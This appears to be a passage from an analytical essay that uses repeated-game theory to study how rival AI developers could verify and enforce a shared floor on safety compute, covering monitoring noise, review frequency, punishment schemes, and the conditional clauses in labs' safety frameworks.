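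Rivals also cannot reliably infer a breach from a developer's progress in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports data that Anthropic released in December on Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because later training improved them. According to a METR estimate that the article cites, OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, but measures of capability have not sped up to match. A rival that treated sudden progress as a sign of a breach could reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure it used.

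Outsiders have also misjudged how much compute developers use. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI had warned in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that its estimates of developers' total compute were more tentative than its usual data.

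Training compute is only part of a developer's total, but a similar error in the total could cause a false alarm. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for safety. If outsiders measure the safety compute correctly but estimate the total at 150, the safety share appears to be 6.7%, and the developer seems to have breached a 10% floor. More reviews using the same method would repeat the error.

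Lower training needs could also make a breach easier to hide. backslashN (2026) argued in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that the statement covered most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest ones might have needed more compute. Either way, monitoring only the largest training runs would miss much of the work that must be counted toward a floor.

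### Research that serves both safety and capability

Even complete records don't settle which work counts as safety effort. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A developer can't easily divide the compute for such a training run between safety and capability.

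Whether a developer complies could depend on how mixed work is counted. Suppose it spends 6% of its compute on pure safety research and 8% on research that serves both safety and other goals. Its safety share is 6% if the mixed work doesn't count, 10% if half of it does and 14% if all of it does. A strict rule discourages research that may be valuable for safety, while a generous one lets a developer meet the floor with work it would have done anyway.

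Dean and Larsen (2026) use the strict rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a plan for slowing AI development by moving compute from capability research to other uses. They count as capability work anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Companies would log every computing job, classify it with the help of AI and human reviewers, and publish their totals, perhaps every two weeks, for a third party to audit.

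Their example of a company that isn't slowing down would pass or fail a 10% floor depending on whether monitoring for misuse counts as safety effort. The company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for systems that detect misuse by customers. If all the other research concerns safety, safety makes up 5.9% of research compute. Counting the misuse detectors as well raises the share to 11.1%.

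Dean and Larsen would also have companies describe perhaps 30 projects that they classify as something other than capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to each project's compute. This would be a strong check on relabelling. If a developer spent 5% on safety and reported 10%, about half the sampled projects would really be capability research. If it spent 9% and reported 10%, the sample would still include at least one such project about 96% of the time. Recognizing such a project from the company's description would be harder than sampling one.

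They argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough for a slowdown like their example, which cuts capability research from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, it is larger than the gap between 10% and 5%. A limit on capability research could therefore be easier to verify than a floor under safety research, because the amounts are larger.

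Even evaluators with good access may not reach a clear verdict. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. An agreement could allow for this by letting evaluators report that a case is unclear. Suppose the poor signal (p = 0.5, q = 0.3) combines clear and doubtful findings of a breach, and clear findings occur in 30% of reviews after a breach and 5% after compliance. If only clear findings ended the floor, a δ of 0.83 would be enough to sustain it.

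## How often developers act, report and review

The examples so far have mostly assumed that developers set their effort, see the evidence and respond once per period, but these steps can happen at different rates. A company can reassign chips overnight, an evaluator might log compute every day, and rivals might meet twice a year to decide whether the floor still holds. "Frequent interaction" could refer to any of the three. When the evidence is noisy, doing all of them more often can make a floor harder to sustain.

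### Three frequencies

With perfect evidence, a shorter period Δ always makes the floor easier to sustain, because it moves the discount factor, δ = e^(−ρΔ), closer to 1. For the impatient developers, switching from half-yearly to monthly decisions raises δ from 0.37 to 0.85, above the 0.5 that a 10% floor requires.

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compared lowering the interest rate, shortening the time players must stick to an action, and shortening the delay before they receive accumulated information. All three have the same effect when players observe each other perfectly, but when they don't, acting or reporting more often can reduce cooperation.

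The ability to change effort between reports matters less than it may seem. Suppose a developer must average 10% over a quarter. Staying at 10% costs it 10 units, while spending 5% for half the quarter and 15% for the rest costs 12.5, because costs rise with the square of the share. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, reason similarly about firms that restrict output. In their model, how much firms can collude depends on the slower of two rates, how often they can act and how often they see market data.

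### Bad news and good news

Pearce and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma in which informative events occur at random moments. An event is bad news if a breach makes it more frequent, as with serious safety incidents, and good news if a breach makes it rarer, as with important safety results.

Bad news deters breaches well however often developers review it. Suppose incidents occur on average once in five years when both developers comply and once a year when one breaches. Over a short period of Δ years, the chance of an incident is about 0.2Δ if both comply and 1Δ if one breaches, and a breach gains 2.5Δ. All three are proportional to Δ, so a shorter period doesn't change the comparison. If the floor ends at the first incident, its future value to each patient developer (ρ = 0.5) is 2.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 3.6. A breach adds 0.8 incidents a year, so the breaching developer loses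 about 2.9 a year in expected future value, more than the 2.5 it gains. Compliant developers earn about 9.3 on average.

A short period without good news is weak evidence of a breach. Suppose important safety results appear four times a year if both developers comply and once a year if one breaches. The chance of a week without a result is then 93% under compliance and 98% under a breach. The ratio between these chances is far below the two-to-one that the grim trigger requires, so punishing an empty week can't sustain the floor at any level of patience. An empty half-year is much more informative, with a 14% chance under compliance and 61% under a breach. If the patient developers fixed their effort for six months at a time and ended the floor after an empty half-year, a 10% floor would hold and they would earn about 9.2. If they could adjust sooner, a developer could neglect safety for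 the rest of the half-year once a result appeared.

### Evidence that accumulates gradually

Much of the evidence about safety effort would come in small, noisy pieces. Sannikov and Skrzypacz analysed this case for two firms that sell identical goods and see only a fluctuating market price. They assumed that information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and that firms can react to it quickly. They also assumed that the price depends on total output, so the price doesn't reveal which firm cheated. As the time between moves shrinks towards zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to what they would earn by competing.

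The proof compares how fast the gain from cheating and the false-alarm rate shrink as firms make decisions more often. If they decide a hundred times as often, the gain from cheating for one period falls to a hundredth. To deter cheating, the firms need a price test under which cheating raises the chance of a price war by about a hundredth as much as before. But each test now uses much less information, and its false-alarm rate falls only to about a tenth, roughly in proportion to the square root of the period's length. With a hundred times as many tests, the firms suffer about ten times as many false alarms a year. As decisions become still more frequent, price wars eventually use up everything the firms gain by colluding.

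In the paper's numerical example, a firm would earn 12.5% more from an equal share of monopoly profit than from competing. If firms act a hundred times a year, colluding can earn them at most 1.5% more than competing. Collusion can be impossible even when anyone could tell from the price level whether the firms are colluding, because deterrence depends on how much a brief spell of cheating changes the price.

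Payments between the firms don't solve the problem. If one firm must compensate the other when the price is low, the recipient has a reason to overproduce and push the price down.

The result also covers partnerships in which each partner's effort benefits both but costs only the partner that makes it. The running example meets the paper's assumptions for that case because the benefit rises steadily with total effort and each developer's cost rises with the square of its own effort. If rivals saw only a noisy, gradually changing measure of the industry's overall safety and could react to it almost instantly, they could sustain hardly any effort above 5%.

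Laboratory evidence also supports this. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people play a repeated output game with noisy prices and varied how long they had to wait before changing output. Quick reactions normally make collusion easier, but this advantage disappeared under imperfect monitoring.

### Reviewing six months together

Developers can reduce false alarms by pooling evidence before they judge it. Suppose they earn the running payoffs every month and have a monthly δ of 0.97, or a ρ of about 0.37 a year. A joint indicator is bad in 20% of months when both comply and in 50% of months when one breaches. After an alarm, they abandon the floor permanently.

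If any bad month counts as an alarm, the future value of the floor is

W = 2.5 / (1 − 0.97 × 0.8) ≈ 11.2

Multiplying by 1 − δ, or 0.03, turns this into an average of about 0.3 a month, so each developer earns about 7.8, barely more than the 7.5 it would earn without a floor. A developer that breaches loses 0.97 × 0.3 × 11.2, or about 3.2 units, and gains 2.5, so nobody breaches, but the floor still lasts only five months on average.

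Now suppose the developers review six months at once and end the floor if three or more were bad. Compliant developers fail such a review 9.9% of the time. Over six months the floor is worth 13.9 units after discounting, and δ⁶ is 0.833, so

W = 13.9 / (1 − 0.833 × 0.901) ≈ 55.8

This adds about 1.7 a month, for an average payoff of 9.2. A developer that breaches in one month changes the verdict only if exactly two of the other five months are bad, which has a 20.5% chance. Its breach therefore raises the chance of failure by 0.3 × 20.5%, or 6.1 percentage points, and it loses about 2.9 units as a result, more than the 2.5 it gains. Longer breaches are less tempting. A developer that breaches in all six months gains 13.9 units and loses 25.9.

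Developers would breach under a threshold of four bad months, because a single month's breach gains 2.5 units and loses only about 1. The loss is small because the breach raises the chance of failing a review by only 1.5 percentage points. If developers did comply, they would do better under this threshold, failing only 1.7% of reviews and earning 9.8.

| Months per review | Bad months that end the floor | Chance that compliant developers fail | Average payoff if both comply | Deters a one-month breach? |
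|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 7.8 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 8.7 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 9.9% | 9.2 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 1.7% | 9.8 | No |
| 12 | 4 | 20.5% | 9.2 | Yes |

Pooling six months into one review helps because the same threat deters a breach in any of those months. With monthly reviews, a threat just strong enough to deter a breach lowers compliant developers' payoff by 2.5 × 0.2 / 0.3, or about 1.7 units, every month. They could therefore earn at most about 8.3, however patient they were and even if they softened their response to a bad month. With six-month reviews and a threshold of three, the corresponding loss is about 4 units per review, or 0.7 a month.

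Waiting longer to review also delays punishment, and a later punishment deters less. In this example, a yearly review does no better than a half-yearly one, and with a two-year review no threshold deters a breach in the first month. The impatient developers couldn't keep a 10% floor with this indicator at any review length.

The remaining way to strengthen the agreement is to gather more evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measure a breach's detectability by how much it changes the probabilities of the possible signals. They prove that

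gain from a breach ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs)

where each term is an average over the course of play. Cooperation fails if detectability per period is much smaller than the discount rate per period. Dividing the same flow of evidence into shorter periods reduces both in proportion, so it makes the developers no more patient in the sense that matters. Doubling the evidence gathered each month would roughly double the ratio.

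They also prove a near converse: when each player has its own independent signal, cooperation is possible if detectability is large enough relative to discounting and no signal is too rare. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), the relevant quantity is information per player, so an evaluator that spread a fixed effort over more developers would weaken the agreement.

### Keeping the monthly results sealed

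The six-month figures assume that developers don't see the indicator until the review. If they did, the sixth month would affect the verdict only when exactly two of the first five had been bad. About 80% of the time, the verdict would already be settled, so a breach in the last month would bring no extra penalty.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe how this spreads backward in time. A firm that sees good early results can relax later, and one that sees bad results can make up for them, so each has less reason to restrain itself early on. Each also expects its rival to help repair a bad record, which weakens its restraint further. Their remedies slow the flow of information. Firms can collude if they ignore the continuous price and rely on a survey that an independent agency publishes at fixed intervals. A delay before they see prices can also help.

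The lysine cartel's monthly sales reports did something similar by pooling a month of sales at a time. The cartel introduced the reports after failing to enforce a target price. Prices had fallen, and European producers blamed the American firm ADM. ADM was overproducing, but the European producers couldn't prove it from the market price.

An agreement to review slowly is open to cheating. If firms can secretly choose how quickly they see prices or change output, each prefers to be as fast as possible, and collusion collapses. Developers who had agreed on half-yearly reviews would likewise want to see the results early. An evaluator could collect compute records every day but release only a verdict, on fixed dates. Developers could also commit their compute budgets a quarter ahead, which would make a leak harder to exploit.

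### Acting at once on conclusive evidence

Some evidence shouldn't wait for the next review. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, prove that when two players act often, information that arrives gradually can support cooperation only through transfers from one player to the other. Sudden, informative events can also support it by triggering punishments that hurt both players.

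They illustrate the difference with two partners who each earn 2 if both work and nothing if neither does. If only one works, the shirker earns 4 and the worker loses 1. When the partners see only a continuous, noisy stream of revenue and can react quickly, they can average at most 1.5 each. Suppose instead that shirking causes more frequent sudden losses, which arrive at a rate of 0.25 when both work and 3.25 when one shirks. If each partner gives up two thirds of a unit of future earnings after every loss, neither gains by shirking. These punishments cost each partner about 0.17 on average, so very patient partners can earn about 1.83 each.

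An internal order to relabel capability research as safety work might be conclusive evidence that a developer had breached a safety effort floor. Even a small chance of finding such evidence would greatly improve the six-month review. The threshold of four bad months failed because the loss from a one-month breach was only about 1 unit, less than the 2.5 units gained. If each month of breach also had a 2.1% chance of producing evidence that never appears when developers comply, and the floor ended as soon as that evidence appeared, the loss would slightly exceed the gain. Developers could then use the higher threshold and earn 9.8.

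The agreement would need to define proof narrowly, because if compliant developers faced even a 1% chance each month of a mistaken finding, their average payoff would fall to about 9.3, little better than under the stricter threshold of three.

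## Punishments that rivals would actually carry out

Even conclusive evidence of a breach deters a developer only if the developer expects its rivals to act on that evidence. The punishment must outweigh the gain from breaching, and the rivals must prefer carrying it out to ignoring the breach. The grim trigger meets both conditions in the running example, but it ends the floor permanently after one breach. Developers could also use punishments that are shorter, harsher or less damaging to safety.

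### How long a punishment must last

Suppose that after a breach both developers drop to 5% for T periods and then return to 10%. The breach brings 2.5 units at once and costs 2.5 units in each of the T periods that follow, so complying pays at least as well when

δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ 1

At δ = 0.9, a one-period punishment is slightly too short, but two periods are more than enough (0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71). At δ = 0.6, two periods give a sum of only 0.96, so three are needed (1.18). The patient developers, with a δ of 0.78 per half-year, would need two periods, or a year. For the impatient developers, the sum never exceeds 0.58, so a return to 5% can't protect a 10% floor however long it lasts.

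This threat is credible for the same reason as the grim trigger: while the punishment lasts, 5% is each developer's best choice anyway.

### The harshest credible threat

A rival could punish a breacher more harshly than by returning to 5%. If the rival spent nothing on safety, the breacher could earn at most 2.5 units per period, its minmax payoff. A developer that expected this punishment to last forever would comply at any δ of at least (12.5 − 10) / (12.5 − 2.5), or 0.25. But spending nothing also lowers the punisher's payoff by 2.5 units per period, so it needs some reason to carry out the threat.

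Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed how to design punishments that players would actually carry out. The players agree in advance on a schedule of actions for punishing each player. Anyone who departs from a schedule, including a punisher who is too lenient, is punished next. Abreu proved that a scheme of this kind, using the worst credible punishment for each player, can sustain any outcome that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain. An earlier paper, *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), applied the idea to identical firms that restrict output. After a breach, the firms carry out what economists call a stick-and-carrot punishment: they fight a short price war that is worse for them than ordinary competition, then go back to colluding. They endure the price war because refusing would postpone the return to collusion.

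In the running example, the punishment could be one period in which both developers spend nothing on safety and earn nothing. They then return to spending 10%, unless one of them refused to take part, in which case the punishment restarts. A developer gains 2.5 units by breaching the floor or by spending 5% during the punishment, but in either case it earns 0 instead of 10 in the next period. Neither deviation is profitable when 10δ ≥ 2.5, so the scheme is credible down to a δ of 0.25, and even the impatient developers could keep a 10% floor.

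More patient developers can use a milder punishment. If both developers drop to x% for one period, each loses 0.1 × (10 − x)² units. Dropping to 4.7% is enough at δ = 0.9, and to 3.5% at δ = 0.6. The impatient developers would have to drop to 1.7%.

A price war hurts the firms in a cartel but benefits their customers, whereas AI developers that punish each other by cutting safety work put everyone else at risk. In the earlier variant where outsiders gain one unit from each point of safety effort, they lose 20 units from one period at 0% and 30 from three periods at 5%. A short, harsh punishment is therefore better for outsiders if the harm is proportional to the missing effort. It probably isn't proportional, because a developer that stopped monitoring its models for even one quarter might allow an accident or a theft that no later effort could undo.

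The punishers would run the same risk, which makes the threat less believable than the formal test suggests. The example assumes that earnings recover as soon as safety spending does, but a company that disbanded its safety teams couldn't reassemble them a quarter later, and many of the researchers would have gone elsewhere. The threat is also weakest against the developers that most need deterring, because a developer that sees little value in safety work thinks it loses little when its rival stops doing any. Rivals could threaten to race on capabilities instead, but how well that works depends on who is ahead.

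### Forgiveness and penance

The milder punishments have a different weakness, which is that both developers would prefer to cancel them. Once a breach is over, both would earn 10 by forgiving it and only 7.5 by returning to 5%. If they are in regular contact, as the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to be, one can propose a fresh start and the other gains by accepting. A developer that foresees this will breach, collect its 12.5 units and then propose a fresh start. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that no player would gain by abandoning the plan alone, and the players may still all gain by agreeing to drop it.

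Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, proposed a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position where they would all prefer another position in the same equilibrium. The grim trigger, the temporary return to 5% and the stick-and-carrot scheme all fail this test, because during the punishment both developers would rather go back to the start.

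Cooperation can survive this test if the punishment benefits the punisher. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1989), van Damme showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation if a defector does penance by cooperating for a time while the other player defects. In the running example, the breacher keeps to 10% for one period while its rival drops to 5%. The breacher earns 5 that period and the rival earns 12.5, and then both return to 10%.

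- A developer considering a breach would gain 2.5 units now and lose 5 in the next period, so it complies if 5δ ≥ 2.5.
- A breacher that refuses to do penance and spends 5% earns 7.5 instead of 5. The penance then starts over, so it earns 5 instead of 10 in the next period. It accepts the penance if 5δ ≥ 2.5.
- The rival earns the most it can in a single period, and it would turn down an offer to forgive, because forgiving would reduce its earnings to 10.

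The scheme therefore holds when δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as for the grim trigger. Combined safety effort falls only from 20 points to 15, and only for one period.

Patient developers could make the penance additional safety work. At δ = 0.78, it is enough for the breacher to spend 12.6% for one period while its rival stays at 10%. The breacher earns about 6.7 and the rival 12.6. This penance is more tempting to refuse, because a breacher that spends 5% instead earns 12.5. To deter that, developers could punish a refusal with two periods of the ordinary penance. The arrangement needs a δ of about 0.71.

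| Punishment for a breach of the 10% floor | Lowest δ | Combined safety effort meanwhile (normally 20) | Would the rival rather forgive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 5% permanently | 0.50 | 10 | Yes |
| Both at 5% for three periods | 0.54 | 10 | Yes |
| Both at 5% for two periods | 0.62 | 10 | Yes |
| Both at 0% for one period | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| Breacher at 10% and rival at 5% for one period | 0.50 | 15 | No |
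| Breacher at 12.8% and rival at 10% for one period | 0.71 | 22.8 | No |

A rival that profits from a penance also has a reason to make false accusations, since each successful one earns it about 2.5 extra units. An independent evaluator would therefore have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

### Penalties that leave safety work alone

Developers could also agree on penalties that don't change anyone's safety effort. The simplest is a deposit that each developer leaves with an escrow agent, who gives it away if an evaluator confirms a breach. Nobody has to persuade the breacher to pay, and the agent loses nothing by enforcing the rule. If confirmation takes one period, the deposit must be at least 2.5/δ units. That is 2.8 units at δ = 0.9 and 6.8 for the impatient developers, about two thirds of what they earn in a period. A large enough deposit works at any level of patience above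 zero. Giving the money to a safety research fund rather than to the rival would remove the motive for false accusations.

Antitrust law limits any penalty that developers impose jointly. Felstead notes that consequences for defection would help prove an unlawful agreement between competitors.

A company that breaches the floor could also lose access to shared resources. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges deals in which AI companies pool computing power or exchange data. It charges a fee for each deal, spends the money on alignment research, and excludes companies that go around it to avoid the fee. The threat of exclusion deters this if the saved fee is smaller than the discounted value of future deals. Suppose one deal per period is worth 3 units to each participant after a fee of 1 unit. A company then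 has no reason to avoid the fee if its δ is at least 0.25. If the intermediary also excluded companies for breaching a 10% floor, a δ of 0.45 would be enough to deter a breach.

Exclusion is harder to enforce than this calculation suggests. Two companies that have met through the intermediary could keep dealing privately, and a company that shunned a breacher would lose a profitable partner. The deals also speed up AI development, which is why Kapelko sets the fee to match the expected harm. For a safety effort floor, it also matters which resource is withheld, because withholding compute would slow a breacher down, while withholding safety research would make its models more dangerous.

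Journalists impose a penalty when they expose a company, and they do so for their own reasons. The pressure can work. After a Vox investigation, OpenAI removed the contract terms that had stopped departing employees from criticizing it. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled this kind of pressure with a population of AI developers and a population of users, who can pay for reports on which developers are safe. If all users follow reports that are right with probability q, a safe developer wins a share q of them and an unsafe one wins 1 − q. Safety therefore pays when

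(2q − 1) × (value of being adopted) > cost of safety

If safety costs 40% of the value of being adopted, reports must be right more than 70% of the time. In the simulations, cooperation collapsed when reports were too unreliable, or when safety or good reporting cost too much. The arrangement also weakens once nearly all developers are safe, because a user then does better by trusting everyone than by paying for reports.

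Job candidates can impose a similar penalty by going elsewhere. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that when new recruits had chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Almost without fail, he wrote, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates did so. He added that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei has an interest in this account, since it supports Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. Candidates also respond to practices they can see, and they can't see what share of compute goes to safety unless someone publishes it. Customers may even reward a breach if it produces a better model.

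Governments can impose stronger penalties, such as fines or the loss of public contracts. But a government that relies on a company's models may hesitate to exclude it from those contracts.

Developers could also link the floor to their other dealings. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies firms that meet in several markets and can answer cheating in one by retaliating in all of them. Suppose two developers with a δ of 0.4 also share a data centre. Cheating on that arrangement would gain a developer 1 unit, while keeping it is worth 3 units to that developer in every later period.

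| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Discounted loss if the agreement ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10% safety effort floor | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Shared data centre | 1 | 2 |
| Both, linked | 3.5 | 3.67 |

The floor would fail alone but holds when a breach of either agreement ends both. Linking helps only because the punishment for breaching the data centre agreement is larger than it needs to be to deter a breach. If the second agreement were a copy of the first, the gains from a breach and the losses from punishment would both double, and the developers would still need a δ of 0.5. This matches Bernheim and Whinston's finding that contact across identical markets doesn't help identical firms collude. Linking also makes a false alarm more damaging, since it would end both agreements.

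### Conditional clauses in developers' own policies

Some developers' safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous, already include clauses that depend on what competitors do. These conditional strategies concern safeguards on models, not shares of labour or compute, but they show how these companies expect to respond to a less careful rival.

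OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explains the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

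This resembles a trigger strategy, since OpenAI maintains its safeguards until a rival falls short. But the conditions make it a weak punishment, and the clause does more to protect OpenAI from being the only careful developer than to deter others from carelessness. In the running example, a developer following a similar rule might respond to a breach by dropping from 10% to 6%, still above the breacher's 5%. The breacher would then earn 8.5 units per period instead of 7.5, and the δ needed to deter it would rise from 0.5 to 0.63.

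The clause may not last in this form. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

Anthropic has moved from an unconditional promise to conditional ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It replaced that policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An appendix lists three commitments that depend on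 competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own work if necessary.
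- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

The second commitment reverses the order of the grim trigger, because Anthropic is bound only once it has strong evidence that everyone else is careful. If every developer adopted this rule, none would be bound at the start, and all could remain unbound even if each was willing to match the others. Neither of the first two commitments applies when a competitor is close behind and can't show that its models are safe, although this is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

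These commitments may already matter. One test for a "highly capable" model is whether it can double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. The first commitment covers models that Anthropic will imminently develop, so the filing could trigger it if Anthropic also had clear evidence of a lead.

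Anthropic's board can also approve changes to the rules after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the July version revised the threshold on which the commitments depend. Rivals can't rely fully on a strategy that Anthropic can rewrite before having to follow it, although the company must publish each change by the day it takes effect.

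Google DeepMind's clause was the least specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It didn't specify what evidence would count or how far it might relax its own measures, so a rival couldn't predict the consequences of a breach.

### Models of punishment in an AI race

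The Anh Han and colleagues have studied whether developers would come to punish each other without planning to. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more than their own. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing to a large prize that takes an average of W rounds to reach at normal speed. A safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability pᵣ suffers a disaster and loses everything.

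If the prize is large enough, speed and risk decide the outcome. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better on average if s × (1 − pᵣ) is more than 1. An unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Because of this extra reward, imitation favours safety only if 3s × (1 − pᵣ) is less than 1. At s = 1.5, this gives three regions:

| Risk of disaster (pᵣ) | Better for the developers together | What imitation favours |
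|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

The dilemma arises in the middle region, and simple reciprocity doesn't solve it. Han and colleagues added tit-for-tat players, but this made no difference, because by the time such a player responds, its unsafe rival is a round ahead and goes on to win the prize.

An extension of the model adds safe players who punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, at some cost to their own speed. In practice, a developer might do this by refusing to collaborate or by reporting misconduct. If punishment reduces both speeds by 1, the punisher stops and its rival continues at a third of its former speed. With W = 100, the risk above which imitation favours punishers over unsafe players then falls from 0.78 to about 0.60. If punishment stops both players, the threshold falls to 0.33, and punishers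 are favoured throughout the dilemma region. But safe players who never punish can spread among the punishers, because they do equally well while everyone is safe. Unsafe players can then exploit them, so the population may cycle between the three strategies.

Punishment that burdens the punisher little and is highly effective can also suppress unsafe development in the low-risk region, where developers would be better off without safety precautions. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. However, they measure welfare only by the developers' own earnings, and a disaster reduces the earnings of only the developer that took the risk. Counting harm to the public would shrink the region in which unsafe development is desirable.

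Rewards avoid over-regulation in the model. A safe player can help another safe player speed up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. If the help adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, the risk above which imitation favours the rewarding strategy over unsafe development falls to 0.44. Players who accept help without giving any always do better than those who give it, so few players offer rewards for long. In most of the dilemma region, punishment is at least as effective.

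Voluntary commitments make punishment more precise in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), where developers can promise each other to be safe and only those who break a promise are punished. A developer that declines to promise can take risks without being punished, but committed punishers then develop unsafely too, so it can't exploit them. At s = 1.5, uncommitted unsafe developers dominate when the risk is low, committed punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma region, and developers that are safe without any commitment dominate at higher risks. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers promise to be safe and then cheat.

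A safety effort floor has the same structure, since it binds only the developers that sign it. But the model describes a population of 100 players that imitate one another, not a few companies that plan ahead, and it may not predict individual decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on a related race game played by one of Alibaba's Qwen language models. The evolutionary model predicted unsafe play 99.2% of the time at low risk, 98% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. The language model never played unsafe at any of these risk levels when the game was presented as a technology race, but it played unsafe up to about a third of the time under other descriptions of the same game.

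## When a breach builds a lasting lead

The running example assumes that each period starts afresh. But in AI development, a model trained with diverted compute keeps its value after the breach ends, and it may help build the next model.

Suppose that, in the example, one period of breach gives a developer a lead worth 1 extra unit in every later period, even after the floor has collapsed. The developer then earns 8.5 per period under the grim trigger's punishment instead of 7.5, and the δ needed to deter it rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If the lead is worth 2.5 units per period, the developer earns as much after the floor collapses as it did before the breach, so the punishment can't deter it, however patient it is.

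### Games that can't start afresh

The folk theorems for changing games don't cover many games with irreversible moves. In *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) proved one for players who see only noisy public signals. It covers games in which no single player can make a situation permanent, so the others can ensure that today's situation hardly matters in the distant future. A decisive lead in AI would violate this condition, as would a disaster that ended the industry.

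*Catastrophe and Cooperation* (Heijnen and Dam, 2018) models countries that pay to reduce the chance of a climate catastrophe that would permanently lower their output. The usual folk theorem fails in this model because countries can punish each other only before the catastrophe, and a very patient country cares mainly about the long period after it. The running example has the same weakness if a catastrophe that nobody can influence has a 60% chance of striking after each period. A breacher then faces only two thirds of a period of punishment on average, so it loses 1.7 units and gains 2.5, even if it doesn't discount the future.

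Heijnen and Dam also found that more patient countries may agree to do less about the risk. In their model, countries can postpone the catastrophe but can't avoid it forever, and very patient countries see little value in postponing it.

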